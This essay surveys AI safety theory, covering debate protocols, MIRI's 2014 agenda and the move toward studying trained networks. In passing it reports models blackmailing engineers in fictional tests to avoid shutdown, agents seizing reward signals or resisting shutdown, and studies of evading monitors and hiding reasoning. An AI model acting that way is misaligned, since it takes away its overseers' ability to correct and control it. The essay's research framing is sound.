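The power-seeking theorems describe optimal policies, so they may not predict how trained networks behave in new situations, where the networks may not be close to optimal. In the off-switch game, even a system very close to the ideal can behave differently from it, because a little uncertainty about what people want can be enough to make deferring to them worthwhile when they seldom err.

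### Debate between unlimited debaters

Research on debate as an approach to AI safety began with a theorem about ideal agents that was misleading about what limited ones could do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, and rewarding the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty would be the best strategy even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

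Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Only 10 are above 50, so her opponent, Bob, challenges that half, and Alice must divide it in turn. After about seven rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a range up to $2^{100}$, the debate would take about 100 rounds, while counting directly would mean checking about $10^{30}$ numbers.

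More generally, let $H$ be the judge's verdict on a question $q$ after a series of statements $x_0,x_1,\dots$. Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1,$$

which means that she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. This is how Shannon's perfect player identifies a winning position. Irving and colleagues used a standard theorem to show that optimal debaters with a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. A fast judge working alone could check only answers that come with short proofs.

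The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob can challenge the right half only if he knows how many primes each half contains, which may require the long calculation that the debate was supposed to avoid. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system can play optimally. They hoped that debaters close to the optimum would also be honest, but called this "far from a solid argument". In a small experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier by revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier's accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This result was encouraging, but both agents could see the whole image, so an honest one could easily find evidence.

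### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but couldn't fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range that Alice is right about, and she will win.

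Debaters with unlimited computing power never have this problem, because Bob would factor the number. The theorem assumes that both sides have this power, including the honest side, but no real debater has it. A worst-case guarantee should make generous assumptions only about the dishonest debater's abilities.

### Giving the honest side a limit

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob only has to read through the argument and find a bad step. The judge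 needs to make only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is.

They also covered judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out clearly flawed ones. Alice might say that 75% of people would call a particular study flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. The number of judgements needed is still fixed if small errors in them can't add up to a large error in the conclusion.

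The 2023 debate protocol requires an argument that an AI can write out in full and that people could in principle check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short. Debaters would then have to break the question down piece by piece, as in the original proposal, and the obfuscated arguments problem would return. The protocol also assumes that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

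*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the piece-by-piece method but has Bob give a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of finding the error. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to how far off it is, and if she is wrong, she loses the same amount.

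In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. These chances add up to one, which fits his view that the number isn't prime. Suppose Alice always says that his figure is too high. Nine times in ten the range she picks is empty and she gains 0.1, but the tenth time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She can do better only if she knows where the factor is. Alice's obfuscation no longer helps her, because she can't find the error in Bob's figures, just as he can't find the error in her argument.

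Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her gains small using not much more computing power than she has. But the extra computing power he needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each round. This factor is about 500 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice has a harder task, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every claim she makes. She is sure to do well only if her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a $\rho$ of 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a $\rho$ of 10. With $d$ rounds of debate, training needs on the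 order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal. Five rounds would need about 1,000 debates when $\rho$ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, so the definition has to be exact.

| Version | Honest side | Dishonest side | Main remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Optimal play |
| 2023 | Polynomial time | Unlimited | The AI can write out the whole argument in a form people could check, and can predict their judgements |
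| 2025 | Bob needs somewhat more computation than a dishonest Alice; an honest Alice must know the answer to every claim she makes | Alice is limited, but a dishonest Bob may be unlimited | The honest argument is stable, and good results on average are enough |

The 2025 protocol rejects a correct answer if no stable argument for it exists. This is safer than accepting a false answer, but it may rule out much of mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such claims to computer-checked proofs. All three versions also rely on human judgements being correct at the final step.

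The 2025 theorem still idealises the designer. It proves that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that would build him, but every step needs the true answers, which may take exponentially long to compute. Although Bob himself is limited, only an unlimited designer could be sure of finding him. Russell and Subramanian's best program for a given machine has the same weakness. Ordinary training might find a good enough Bob, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

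*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a company would have to establish before it could rely on debate to stop an AI from sabotaging its research. The AI must have become good at debating, and skill at debating must imply that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest while people use it, and the work must tolerate some errors. Theorems about debate mainly support the link between skill and honesty. The other conditions depend on how a particular system turns out after training and on the work it is given.

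## How the choice of model directs research

A model of ideal agents can influence what researchers work on even when a conclusion drawn from it doesn't hold for real systems, because researchers find many of their questions where a model fails. Someone who starts from AIXI will notice that it can't represent its own computer, while someone who starts from a trained network is more likely to notice that it behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. The second problem doesn't arise for AIXI, because its formula fixes what it does after every possible history.

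### MIRI's list of problems

The clearest example is the research agenda Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI in 2014. Each of its six topics corresponds to an assumption in the standard ideal models.

| Topic | Assumption in the ideal | Question in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | The agent is outside its environment | Which environments contain a given agent, and how likely is each? |
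| Decision theory | The result of each action is well defined | What would happen if a program did something that it won't in fact do? |
| Logical uncertainty | The agent knows every consequence of its beliefs | How probable is a statement that it hasn't had time to check? |
| Reasoning about successors | The agent can work out what later agents will do | When can it trust an agent smarter than itself? |
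| Error tolerance | The utility function is correct | How can an agent accept correction if its goals may be wrong? |
| Value specification | Someone has supplied the utility function | How can an agent learn what people value? |

Soares and Fallenstein draw most of these connections themselves. The connection is partly interpretation for error tolerance and value specification, because Soares and Fallenstein present these as problems with any powerful AI.

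Solomonoff induction can treat every program as a possible environment. An agent inside its environment should consider only environments that contain it, but nobody had defined that set or explained what it means to prefer its simpler members. The Legg-Hutter measure has a related gap, since an agent that seizes its own reward signal scores very well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a measure that scores agents by what happens in the world.

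MIRI illustrated logical uncertainty with a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A logically omniscient reasoner who knew exactly which machine was in the box would also know which chute the ball would drop into, but a real reasoner with the same knowledge might not. MIRI's later work on logical induction was a response to this problem.

Error tolerance includes the problem of the shutdown button. Making the agent uncertain about morality doesn't solve this problem, because the agent would still resist changes to how it handles that uncertainty. Limiting the agent's effect on the world is also harder than it sounds, because its memory is a physical part of the world.

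The agenda's decision theory concerns cases such as a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. Under standard causal reasoning, each program should defect, although the two are bound to make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein report a result by Mihály Bárász and colleagues about programs that read each other's code before they play. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Suppose two programs that follow this rule meet, with unlimited time to search for proofs. Let $A$ and $B$ be the statements that each of them cooperates, and let $\Box$ again mean "there is a proof that".

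1. By the programs' rule, $A\leftrightarrow\Box B$ and $B\leftrightarrow\Box A$.
2. If there is a proof of $A\land B$, there is a proof of each part, so both programs cooperate. Hence $\Box(A\land B)\to(A\land B)$.
3. Step 2 is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of $A\land B$, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which stops a parent agent from trusting its successor, allows two programs with no prior interaction to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. No opponent can exploit these programs, because they defect unless they can prove that the opponent will cooperate.

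The ideal was one of several things that determined the list. Soares and Fallenstein also looked for problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered more for safety than for capability, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. They left out program verification, for example, because it already had an active research community. But the wish for immediate progress favoured abstract models, since there were no smarter-than-human systems to study in 2014.

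### Decision theory for systems that won't run it

In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger explains that MIRI studied decision theory because puzzles about coordination and about "what would happen if" pointed to gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning. MIRI did not expect advanced AI to run an explicit decision theory. Someone who doesn't understand probability theory might still build a system that reasons with probabilities, as evolution did with humans, but would find it hard to predict which designs would work or to trace a fault to its cause. Bensinger compares decision theory to the law of gravity, which helps engineers plan a rocket even though building one is nothing like discovering the law.

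Bensinger quotes a more exact version from Soares. Let $f(a)$ be how good the universe will be if an AI takes action $a$. The whole problem of AI is then to find

$$a^*=\arg\max_a f(a).$$

Researchers need a decision theory to define $f$, and a theory of logical uncertainty because $f$ is too hard to calculate exactly. Suppose the identical programs face the same payoffs as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Let $q$ be the probability that the other program cooperates.

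| How to define $f$ | Cooperate | Defect | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the other program's choice fixed | $3q$ | $1+4q$ | Defect |
| Let the other program's choice change too | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

A faster computer would find the maximum of either function sooner, but it wouldn't show which function to maximise.

The comparison with rockets assumes that every capable AI approaches one ideal of reasoning, just as gravity acts on every rocket. Critics dispute this assumption. Shah is unsure that such an ideal exists, and he has also argued that logical induction and updateless decision theory contribute little to understanding a system such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. One reply is that probability theory and game theory contributed a great deal to such systems, so newer theories might do the same if they succeed.

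Developers have since built very capable language models without solving the problems on MIRI's list. Bensinger had allowed for this, but worried more that the builders of such a system wouldn't understand it well enough to predict or repair it. Recent experience gives that worry some support.

### Questions with no place in the ideal

Critics suspect that starting from ideal agents drew attention away from questions that can't be posed in those models. An optimal policy has no training history and is consistent by definition, so researchers can't use it to study what training instils in a system or how a system behaves inconsistently. Models of several ideal agents exist, but researchers can learn little from them about how thousands of limited systems interact.

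Research at AI companies now concentrates on trained systems. Google DeepMind's outputs listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* include a set of tests for stealth in frontier models and a study of whether language models can evade monitors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 18 months. Part of the reason is that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

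Experiments in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* support the same conclusion. During midtraining, a stage between a model's initial and final training, researchers trained a model on documents that had made models less aligned in earlier work. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents were aligned or misaligned.

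*AI safety at the frontier* describes attempts to correct models that had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail but didn't reduce misalignment in separate audits, so the original test became less informative. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour generalised better, which a theorem about optimal policies couldn't have predicted.

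MIRI did consider generalisation, so the criticism is too strong if it means that MIRI overlooked it altogether. In discussing value specification, Soares and Fallenstein imagined training an AI on examples that label happy people as good and suffering people as bad. The simplest generalisation might be that people value human-shaped things that imitate happiness, and the AI might then build simple mechanical dolls. They proposed research on systems that notice ambiguities in their training data and ask people about them. But they treated this as a general problem of learning, and said little about which generalisation a particular kind of network would learn.

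### Failures that have not happened yet

The main reply to the critics is that people who study only present systems will miss failures that appear in more capable ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

*Returning to ARC* applies this argument to monitoring and control. Even people who are optimistic about these methods typically expect them to break down at some point, when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will be, and different methods may well fail together. If three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, all three will fail one time in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they share a single cause of failure.

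Researchers can anticipate some of these failures by comparing successive models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Detecting this trend did not require a model of an ideal agent. The reply is more persuasive about failures that weaker models show no sign of, but even there it supports only the claim that researchers need some theory of more capable systems, which could be a theory of limited agents.

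### How the work fared

The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's programme dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give it. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results, four on logical uncertainty and one on programs that reason about programs like themselves. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and eight outside academics also reviewed them. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only one adviser and one staff member, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

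The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar was an exception, and its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that solving them was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

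The judgement of quality is weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked the time for a long exchange. Suppose there was a 70% chance of a poor review if MIRI had made good progress and a 90% chance if it hadn't. A poor review should then lower a reader's confidence in good progress only from 50% to about 44%. The selection also favoured newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

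The advisers' judgement of the agenda's relevance has held up better. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning, the case in which the advisers expected the agenda to help least.

The size of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI is a poor measure of what it thought of the theory. It gave MIRI \$500,000 for one year, but would have recommended \$1.5 million a year for two years if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible. It cited uncertainty about its own assessment, the value of having researchers with different approaches, and MIRI's early work on drawing attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest to date and would support both its 2014 agenda and a newer one on machine learning. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with \$3.75 million over three years.

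MIRI also changed direction several times. From 2017 it put much of its effort into new, mostly private research. In its 2020 strategy update it wrote that this research had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. Neither announcement directly assessed the 2014 agenda, since the first was about a different programme and the second was about how fast the whole field was moving compared with AI.

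### Starting from what the ideal gets wrong

Economists have had much longer than AI researchers to deal with idealised models that fit badly. One AI researcher, who thinks expected utility is a poor model of powerful AI, says game theorists often notice that the classical theory mispredicts something, look for what it left out that can't be ignored, and write a paper about that. Neyman's result about players with limited memory fits this pattern. The researcher's impression is that part of the economics closest to MIRI's subject has spent about forty years studying how people depart from expected utility and why those departures may make sense.

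MIRI also looked for places where the ideal fails, but found most of them by reasoning about the model. Economists could compare their model with what people did, whereas AI researchers in 2014 had no advanced AI to compare theirs with. Researchers can now make that comparison.

Defenders of expected utility sometimes compare it to Newton's theory of gravity, which is extremely useful although it isn't exactly true. Critics reply that physicists know in advance where Newton's theory will fail. Nobody has a comparable rule for when a person or a language model will stop behaving like a maximiser of expected utility.

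Funders now want some theory that starts from trained systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads a research fund called the Alignment Project. One of AISI's research agendas, *Learning Theory*, covers eight areas, beginning with how training unfolds and how its results generalise. The eighth area includes both agent foundations, the subject of MIRI's agenda, and unintended goals inside trained networks. AISI points out that models such as AIXI and standard game theory assume unlimited computation, perfectly observed rewards or a clear separation between agent and environment, and that none of these assumptions holds for the most capable systems. It still wants a theory of what agents should believe, want and do, and recommends papers on AIXI and logical induction as background.

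Several of AISI's questions come from Kosoy's work on limited agents. One asks for a language of hypotheses in which the time needed to plan grows only polynomially with the length of a hypothesis. Another asks for guarantees in worlds with traps, meaning mistakes that an agent can't undo. The usual guarantee concerns regret, which here is the difference between the reward the best policy would collect in $T$ steps and the reward the agent expects to collect. Learning succeeds if the regret per step shrinks to zero. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to nothing forever, with no way back. If the agent picks the left door with probability $p$, its regret is

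$$(1-p)\,T\ \text{ if the left door is the good one},\qquad p\,T\ \text{ if the right door is}.$$

One of these is always at least $T/2$, so no agent can guarantee success in both worlds, whatever its computing power. A useful guarantee needs a further assumption, such as that the agent has an adviser who knows which door is dangerous.

AISI also asks what an agent can safely do if it can't identify the true reward function $R^*$, which represents what people care about. It might still find lower and upper limits,

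$$\underline{R}\le R^*\le\overline{R},$$

that are close enough together to rule out catastrophic actions. If one action is worth between 3 and 5 and another between −100 and 9, a cautious agent can take the first without knowing either value exactly. This is MIRI's problem of value specification in a form that allows for incomplete knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so the limits can't come from behaviour alone.

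### What is known about MIRI's influence

The documents show how MIRI chose its problems, what reviewers thought of the results and how much money Open Philanthropy gave, but they don't show that the field would have studied generalisation or interacting systems sooner if MIRI had started from a different model. MIRI spent only \$1.65 million in 2015, so its own staff can account for little of the attention that went to other topics. Open Philanthropy guessed that supporting MIRI generally wouldn't draw researchers away from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI companies. The language models whose generalisation researchers now study also didn't exist in 2014.

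MIRI may have had a larger effect through its ideas. Open Philanthropy credits it with writing in depth about aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when very few others paid the subject much attention, and with inspiring or assisting other researchers. MIRI's ideas could have led people to expect AI systems to resemble ideal agents, but they could also have drawn some of the people who now study trained networks into the field. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. Bensinger's claim that developers would build safer systems if they understood decision theory better is also untested, because the theory isn't finished.
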